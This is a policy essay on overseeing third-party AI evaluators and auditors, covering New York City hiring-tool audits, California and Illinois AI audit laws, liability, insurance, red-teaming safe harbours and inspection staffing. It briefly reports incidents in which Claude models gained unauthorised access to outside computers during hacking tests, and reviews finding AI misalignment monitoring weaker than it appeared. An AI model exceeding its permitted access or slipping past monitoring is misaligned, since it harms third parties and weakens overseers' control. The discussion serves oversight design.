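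The city chose the main measure, so auditors run a test they did not design. They calculate an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. The law sets no passing score, but an employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

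Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some used no automated tool and others could decide that the law did not cover theirs. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Employers with bad results may also have decided that they did not have to publish them, which could explain the good ratios.

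Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations. Fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation also gave many employers little to fear from a complaint.

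Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. It bases its thresholds on revenue and computing power and will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a missing audit should be easy to notice. But officials there, as in New York City, may see only what companies choose to show them. To avoid selective publication, a public body should receive every completed audit, including unfavourable ones, directly from the auditor.

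### SB 813 in court

California's SB 813 initially offered a much larger legal reward. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) describes a version in which the attorney general would designate private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI models. Under an early draft, courts hearing lawsuits over injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise.

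Normally, an injured person has to show that the company was careless, and the company can answer with whatever evidence it has. Under a presumption like this, the court starts by assuming that a certified company was careful, and the injured person has to rebut that assumption. That is hard for someone who cannot see how the company built or tested the model. The certificate is valuable to the company even if the tests behind it are poor, and the private body that issues it has customers who want it cheaply.

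Supporters of legal protection reasonably argue that companies may not volunteer for outside scrutiny if it only creates evidence against them, and that modest protection could persuade them. But it would reward weak tests as much as strong ones unless officials could tell the difference, which they often can't in such a young field.

Legislators replaced this plan with a standards commission, which they also dropped before passing the bill. Under the final text, reproduced by GovBuddy, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim that an AI system caused harm.

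A company can therefore tell a jury about its audit, and the injured person's lawyers can challenge that evidence. They might show that the auditor spent three days on a test that needed three weeks, or that the company ignored a warning in the report. The clause refers only to whether the audit took place, so an audit that found problems could also be relevant. The law does not make a company liable merely for failing to meet one of the identified standards.

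This rule gives companies some reason to want good tests, because an audit that is discredited under questioning may be worse than having no audit. It also makes the test designer's records more important. If a company uses a university's hacking test in its defense, both sides will want to know how the university validated it. The effect depends on cases reaching court, but many companies settle before anyone examines the evidence in public.

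### When evaluators are liable themselves

Evaluators can also face claims over their own mistakes. An AI company might sue one for breach of contract or for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. An investor or insurer who relied on a false report might sue for negligent misstatement. People injured by the model might also sue, although they had probably never heard of the evaluator.

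Courts have limited claims against auditors by people who were not their clients. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence to a lender that had relied on their audit of a borrower, because the judges feared unlimited claims. The court left auditors liable for fraud. Many American states now also allow claims by people the auditor knew would rely on the work. A public body could qualify by having the evaluator address the report to it.

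Courts can treat physical injuries differently. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in a pair of shoes sue the publisher whose magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. In 2021, more than a decade after a scandal over defective breast implants emerged, a French appeals court found that the certifier TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in its work for their manufacturer.

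Anyone who sued an AI evaluator would have to show what a careful evaluator would have done, which is difficult when the field has few settled standards. They would usually also have to show that careful work would have prevented the harm. If a careful evaluation finds a particular flaw only 40% of the time, a claim against even a plainly negligent evaluator could fail, because careful work would more likely than not have missed the flaw too.

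Someone who designs a test but does not run it is further removed from the harm. For example, an AI company might use a test for biology that the designer sold for chemistry. A written statement of what the test does and does not measure protects an honest designer in such cases. It also makes a careless designer easier to hold responsible, because a court can compare the statement with the evidence behind it.

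SB 315 gives injured people no new right to sue but preserves their rights under other laws, so auditors in Illinois can still face ordinary claims. The federal House draft would shield licensed auditors from such claims, which would make their work easier to insure.

### Insurance and the limits of the Arthur Andersen lesson

Few evaluators could pay for a major disaster. SB 315 counts more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as a catastrophe. An evaluator with $5 million in assets and $10 million of insurance could pay at most 1.5% of that, so damages awards or fines beyond what it could pay would add no deterrence.

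Insurance can also be too expensive to buy. If an evaluation carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 million damages award, the expected cost is $500,000, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. That could equal the evaluator's whole fee. An insurer could charge less to evaluators who keep full logs and let others rerun their tests, which would reward good practice. But insurers set prices from past claims, and AI evaluators have almost none. An insurer that cannot tell careful evaluators from careless ones will charge both the same or refuse to cover either.

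Advocates of AI audits often rely on reputation to discipline auditors where lawsuits cannot. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen as proof that one case of fraud can destroy an auditor. Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed in 2002, which frightened the other four.

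Andersen's collapse is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. The firm had a strong reputation to lose, but its Enron audits were still unsound. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half for work other than auditing, so the partners on the account had strong reasons to keep the client. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents, not of auditing badly, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had lost its business. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs.

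The collapse left four large firms, which made regulators more reluctant to risk destroying another. Some kinds of AI test have even fewer evaluators. If only two organisations can assess biological risk, a government that ruins one of them loses half its capacity and leaves the other without competition. Evaluators who understand this may doubt that the government would carry out its threat.

### Why government might carry some liability at first

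A government can make the work insurable by paying part of the largest claims. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers offered about $60 million of cover for each reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975, Congress began replacing the government's share with a fund that reactor owners would pay into after an accident.

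For AI evaluations, suppose an evaluator and its insurer pay the first $5 million of any claim and the government pays the next $95 million. The evaluator would still have a lot to lose, and the insurer could calculate its largest possible loss. The government would cover only honest mistakes by evaluators who had documented their work properly and disclosed their conflicts of interest. It would pay nothing for fraud or for deliberate neglect of known dangers.

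Taxpayers would bear a risk that AI companies create, which is a good reason to charge the companies a fee for the cover. Evaluators might also take less care once someone else pays for the worst outcomes. Excluding the first $5 million from the cover limits this problem, provided the evaluator pays enough of it directly. A fixed end date, perhaps after five years, would force the government to decide whether private insurers could take over.

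This arrangement is easiest to justify for evaluations that a public body has ordered. Officials chose the task and will use the results, so it is unfair to leave a small nonprofit with all the risk. The arrangement is harder to justify for an audit that a company bought to improve its position in court.

### Protecting good-faith evaluators

Evaluators also face legal risks when they do their work well. A company's terms of service may forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but evaluators have to make such attempts to test the safeguards. The company could close the evaluator's account or threaten to sue under anti-hacking laws. Small independent groups working without a company's invitation face the greatest risk.

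*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments by AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help to someone who loses access to the model halfway through a test.

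American law already protects some of this work. In 2022 the Justice Department directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not stop private lawsuits, and "security research" may not cover a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought much of the researchers' difficulty came from companies' terms of service.

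A statute could fill these gaps by protecting anyone who designs or runs an evaluation, provided they avoid other people's data, stop once they have enough evidence of a flaw, and tell the company or a public body before publishing details that could help criminals. Companies object that criminals could claim to be researchers. Registration with a public body before a risky test would help distinguish them, but researchers who test harmless subjects should not have to register. The protection should not cover negligent reports, because an evaluator can act in good faith and still do poor work.

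Evaluators who work under contract need a different protection. SB 315 lets a company impose confidentiality on its auditor. The law's whistleblower section is written for employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents and does not mention outside auditors. An auditor who found evidence of an imminent danger might hesitate to report it to the state for fear of breaking the contract. Legislators could make any contract term unenforceable if it stops an evaluator from reporting a serious danger to officials.

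## Inspecting evaluators, imposing sanctions and staffing the work

An employee who discovers that colleagues invented part of a result can warn officials, but the warning is useful only if someone receives it and has the power to act. Admission rules do not give officials that power, because they apply before an organisation does the work. Supervision covers what comes later, including annual reports, inspections, complaints, orders to correct mistakes and the withdrawal of official recognition.

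### Annual reports and complaints in California

California's two 2026 laws on AI auditing set up different kinds of supervision. Both apply to people who audit AI companies, and neither gives the state any authority over a firm that only designs tests.

| | SB 813 (IVOs) | AB 1405 (registered auditors) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reporting | A yearly report to the agency and the Legislature | An update within 90 days of a material change to its public entry |
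| Investigations | The agency writes its own procedures | The agency may investigate after someone reports a violation |
| Records | Five years for the unredacted version of a report | Ten years for the evidence behind an audit |
| Staff who report misconduct | No specific protection | The auditor may not block or punish them |
| Heaviest sanction | Loss of the IVO title | Loss of the right to do covered audits, and referral to the attorney general |

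An IVO's annual report covers its methods and any changes to its funding, governance or application. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the IVO need not report how many audits it did, how long they took, how often it found a problem, or which of its past results proved wrong. Officials would need that information to decide whom to inspect, for example to spot an IVO that had passed all 40 of its clients.

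The IVO may also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law does not expressly entitle the agency to read that version, but the agency could make access to unredacted records a condition of designation.

Under AB 1405, anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website, and the agency keeps the reports for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years. According to the text published by CalMatters, the agency may investigate "upon receiving a report". Because that wording ties the power to a complaint, officials probably could not inspect an auditor at random.

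Few people are likely to complain. A company that received a lenient audit has no reason to, and the public rarely sees the evidence. New York City's agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The best-informed complaints will come from the auditor's own staff, whom AB 1405 protects reasonably well. An auditor may not use an employment contract to stop an employee from going to the agency, the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and may not retaliate, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the auditor is breaking the law.

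That protection covers employees, but evaluation teams often hire outside experts for short jobs. A virologist who spends two weeks grading answers might be the first to notice that someone later changed the grades. Legislators could extend the protection to contractors and the people who designed the test.

Some of the duties in AB 1405 are easy to enforce because records would clearly show a violation. The law's official summary omits two of them. First, an auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, even if that person would pass the law's general test of independence. Second, an auditor may not evaluate its own work, including an assessment it designed for the same company. This second rule is one of the few parts of the law that affect test designers. For example, a firm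 that sold an AI company a hacking test could not later audit the controls that include that test.

### Corrections, suspension and removal

SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The procedures must take into account failures to follow standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts that impair independence, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The law doesn't rank these failings or specify a sanction for each, though a lapse in cybersecurity could be anything from a weak password to an unreleased model left open to the internet.

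Under AB 1405, any violation is grounds for removing an auditor, but the agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. This is fair to the auditor but can take time, and the law mentions no temporary suspension during a dispute. It also sets no fines of its own. Unless the agency uses its power to write regulations to add intermediate sanctions, it can only warn the auditor informally or remove it, which ends the auditor's business in covered audits.

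The two laws are also poorly coordinated. An IVO that loses its designation under one can keep selling covered audits as long as it stays on the other's registry. The same agency runs both schemes, so it could at least review an IVO under one law after sanctioning it under the other.

A real case shows why intermediate sanctions are necessary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

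No public body licensed or accredited that partner, but suppose one had. It could respond in steps:

1. **Stop the affected tests** the same day, until the evaluator shows that the test environment is closed.
2. **Issue a corrective order** with a deadline of a few weeks. The evaluator would fix the fault, search its old logs for similar cases and help to notify anyone affected.
3. **Suspend the evaluator for hacking tests only** if it misses the deadline or if inspectors find the same fault again.
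4. **Remove it** if it hid the incidents, falsified records or refused to let inspectors in.

Four incidents may come from one honest mistake, and if a body removed evaluators for honest mistakes, evaluators would soon stop reporting them. Limiting a suspension to one kind of test also matters in a field with so few evaluators, because the organisation could continue its other work, such as chemistry tests.

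AB 1405 sets out a separate process for accountants. If the agency decides that an accounting firm in good standing has violated the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board knows how to discipline accountants but has no particular knowledge of AI testing. When the California Senate's appropriations committee considered an earlier version of the bill in August 2025, the board warned of overlapping responsibilities and extra costs.

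### What inspections did to financial audits

Accounting offers the closest thing to a test of this kind of supervision. Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors pick particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work.

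In 2023, the inspectors concluded that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

The most useful studies of whether inspections improved auditing compare firms that faced inspection with similar firms that did not. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The American inspectors could examine only some of these auditors, because some countries, including China, refused to let them in. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer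 signs of manipulated earnings.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett compared audit firms whose inspections began at different times. Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures more. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that audit firms that inspectors criticised more later gave more adverse opinions on internal controls to clients whose accounts contained errors. These firms also charged higher fees.

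None of these studies assigned inspections at random, as the pollution experiment in Gujarat did, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways. Audit quality is also inferred from signs such as warnings and share prices. Still, the studies use different comparisons and reach similar results, which is fairly good evidence that auditors become stricter when a public inspector may read their files.

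Publishing the inspection results seems to have had less effect. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that clients did not appear to choose audit firms based on their inspection reports. One possible reason is that the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. But this rule gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, and a public body could adopt it for AI evaluators with a deadline of two or three months.

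Inspections may also have reduced the number of audit firms. An earlier study by DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small firms that left the market after the 2002 law. The firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their clients got stricter auditors afterwards. Accounting had enough firms to absorb those losses, but if two or three small AI evaluators left, there might be nobody to test for a particular risk. Inspectors should therefore help a weak newcomer improve before they threaten to remove it.

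Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. They hope it could innovate as quickly as the private sector. The accounting studies support inspection by a body with real powers, but they don't show whether it matters that the PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation rather than a government department.

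### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

A formal system of supervision can still miss the most important check. In the European Union, manufacturers of medical devices choose and pay a "notified body", a private organisation that national authorities have approved to certify devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its quality system for breast implants. For years PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants.

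TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came. The auditors never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong.

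In PIP's case, no one made an unannounced check against records that the company had not prepared for the auditor. EU law now requires surprise audits at least once every five years. For AI evaluators, the equivalent of PIP's invoices might be a computing bill. If an evaluator reports 5,000 attempts in a month at a task that costs about £1 per attempt, but its bill for that month is £800, inspectors should ask what it actually ran.

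In Boeing's case, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let about 1,500 Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, overseen by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people. The new 737 MAX had a system that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. At first, the system worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the surface by 2.5 degrees based on a single sensor's reading. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers said they had not known of the revision. Failures involving the system led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

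The FAA needed a rule automatically returning a delegated decision to its own engineers after a major change. Congress partly supplied one in 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating certain critical findings until the agency had reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would react. In AI, an evaluator might get approval for a hacking test and then change how it scores partial success, or the AI company might give the model new tools after the test. Either change can invalidate the earlier review. A public body could list such changes in advance and require evaluators to report them within a week, since SB 813's annual report would often come too late.

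Boeing's employees were certifying their own company's product, so they were more like an AI company testing its own model than an outside evaluator. TÜV Rheinland was formally independent, but that did not make up for looking at the wrong things.

### Why inspectors need confidential evidence

Inspectors who see only published reports can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. They read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

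METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. An official who had read only the public version might also have accepted that the risk was low, but given the monitoring too much credit for it. That mistake would become dangerous as the models improved, because the monitoring would still be weak once their abilities were no longer limited.

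Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments. But readers can't see the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's reading of them. A public body with a right to the same examples could check that reading, and so inspect the evaluator as well as the company.

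METR's other reviews show how much material an inspector may need. For an earlier review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same day, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research, in which it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An inspector who reads only the evaluator's conclusion cannot judge it when the evidence is that ambiguous.

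Inspectors also have to make sure they receive all the records. Anthropic identified the first three incidents by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident in August only because it was assembling records to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A public body should therefore define the full set of records itself and ask how the evaluator or company searched it. A company may also find its own mistakes because it expects an outsider to read the files.

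Cotra (2026), of METR, criticises confidential review in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. If an evaluator announces only its judgement, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated well, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She also thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend their time producing new evidence.

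Cotra's argument also applies to public inspectors. If an official reads all the evidence in private and reports no problems, the public has to trust the official just as it would have to trust the evaluator. But publishing some evidence would help rival companies or criminals, and Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. The practical approach is to let outside scientists check whatever evaluators can publish and have inspectors review the rest.

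When a public body pays for an evaluation, it can write its inspection rights into the contract. Buyers sometimes miss terms that restrict these rights. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. US federal guidance already tells agencies to keep the ability to test the AI they buy and to write surveillance plans with measurable outcomes. A contract for evaluations could similarly give officials the full logs, access to the people who did the work and the right to visit without notice.

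### How many inspectors a public body needs

Suppose a public body receives 100 evaluations a year. Reviewing the records of one takes 3 staff-days, and reproducing one takes 30. Each inspector can spend 200 working days a year on these tasks.

| Plan | Staff-days | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 100, reproduce none | 100 × 3 = 300 | 1.5 |
| Review all 100, reproduce 10 | 300 + (10 × 30) = 600 | 3 |
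| Reproduce all 100 | 100 × 30 = 3,000 | 15 |

Reproducing every test would take five times as many people as the middle plan, and reviewing every record first would bring the total to 16.5 inspectors. Few governments could find that many specialists. With three people, the body can review every record and reproduce ten tests, and no evaluator will know whether its next test will be among them.

Three inspectors is a minimum. If a review takes 5 days, the middle plan needs four. Three people also can't be experts in virology, hacking and deception by AI models all at once, so the body would have to hire outside specialists by the day. And the calculation leaves out complaints, appeals and incidents, any of which could occupy someone for months. The body would more realistically need an investigator and a lawyer as well.

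### Choosing the ten to reproduce

A purely random choice is fair and hard to predict, but it wastes effort. Suppose that 10 of the 100 evaluations are seriously flawed and that reproducing a flawed one always exposes it. Ten chosen at random would include one flawed evaluation on average, with a 33% chance of including none.

Officials can catch more flawed evaluations if their reviews give any indication of which ones are flawed. Suppose they mark 20 evaluations as suspicious, and 8 of the 10 flawed ones are in that group. Reproducing ten from the group, chosen at random, would catch four flawed evaluations on average. But the two flawed evaluations outside the group would never be reproduced, and evaluators would gradually learn what makes officials suspicious.

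Officials would do better to draw five at random from all 100 and choose the other five from the suspicious group. They would catch about 2.5 flawed evaluations a year on average, and no evaluator could count on escaping inspection. Only the random checks would also give an unbiased estimate of how common flawed evaluations are, though this would take time. If 20 random checks over four years turned up no flaws, officials could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of evaluations were flawed.

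Officials should choose the targeted half mainly by how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. A reassuring result that allowed a company to release a model deserves more attention than a low score on a test that nobody relied on. After that, officials might look for a new method, a result just below a danger threshold, an unusually cheap or quick job, a recent change in funding or senior staff, or an evaluator that never reports a problem. They should also inspect every evaluator at least once every three years, as the PCAOB does with small audit firms. Otherwise, an organisation that does one test a year might go a decade without an inspection.

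The selection of evaluations to inspect has to stay secret. In 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired a former PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about upcoming inspections. The firm's staff used leaked lists to improve the paperwork for audits they knew inspectors would read. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this. A public body that inspects AI evaluators will also lose staff to the evaluators, so it should make the random draw late, tell few people the result, and collect the logs before it announces which evaluations it has picked.

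### Whether inspectors have to build tests themselves

Some of the knowledge needed to judge a test comes from having built one. A person who has spent weeks getting a model to complete a hacking task knows how much better tools can raise its score, and will doubt a report that a model failed if the testers spent only two days on it. Government institutes traced the differences in their first joint mathematics scores to a fault in reading answers, which they could do because their own staff had run the same test.

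The PCAOB is a counterexample to the claim that a body must build evaluations to judge them at all, since its inspectors do not audit companies for the board. But the board hires experienced auditors, so its record shows that inspectors can be useful after they stop practising. It is not evidence about inspectors who never practised. Accounting rules also change slowly, whereas someone who last built an AI evaluation two years ago learned on models that could do far less, with tools that few people still use.

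A small in-house team is the best way to keep that knowledge current. Two or three people could build one or two tests a year, starting with any that need classified information, and spend part of their time helping inspectors reproduce other people's work. They could also borrow expertise. Ho and colleagues describe a task force that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, set up in November 2024 to pool experts from several agencies for national security tests. They also describe a partnership that used the Energy Department's national laboratories.

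An in-house team creates its own conflict of interest. Its members may prefer their own methods and judge rival approaches harshly, and their colleagues have little reason to find fault with their tests. So the people who build tests should advise on sanctions but not decide them. The public body could also pay an outside evaluator to reproduce one of its own tests each year and publish the result, even if it is embarrassing.

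### What public bodies spend

The body in the example would employ eight people: three inspectors, an investigator, a lawyer and three people who build tests. Assuming $250,000 each, including overheads, staff would cost $2 million a year. Computing could cost more. METR used about $400,000 of computing in its six-day inquiry at OpenAI, and ten reproductions on that scale would cost $4 million. Many tests would be far cheaper to run, but the $6 million total is a reasonable figure to compare with actual budgets.

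| Body or scheme | Yearly budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, version of July 2025 | $5–10 million (estimate) | A public list of auditors, complaints and enforcement |
| CAISI | $10 million | Testing models, agreements with companies, guidance |
| British AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Testing models and research |
| CAISI under the House discussion draft | $100 million (proposed) | The same work, plus licensing and supervising IVOs |
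| PCAOB | About $400 million (2025) | Inspecting and disciplining audit firms, setting standards |

These bodies do different jobs, so the table gives only a sense of scale. CAISI would have to spend more than half of its current budget on the eight-person programme, leaving little for its own testing. The British institute could afford the programme much more easily. An accounting regulator has about 40 times CAISI's budget, but it oversees a much larger industry, though one with far more settled methods.

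The appropriations committee published the estimate for AB 1405, which California's Government Operations Agency supplied. The estimate covers the website, program staff, data management, maintenance and complaint handling, but does not mention reproducing audits. Legislators have since changed the bill considerably, for example by delaying the registry from 2027 to 2029, so the real cost may differ. Going by the estimate, though, even a scheme that only lists auditors and responds to complaints could cost as much as the invented body with its own inspectors.

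If 50 auditors registered under AB 1405 and their fees had to cover $5 million a year, each would pay $100,000 annually. At $10 million, each would pay $200,000. A large accounting firm could afford those fees, but a group of three virologists and a programmer could not. The agency can set lower fees, but then the Legislature has to pay the rest. A levy on the largest AI companies would be a better source, since their models create the need for the inspections and the cost would be tiny for them.
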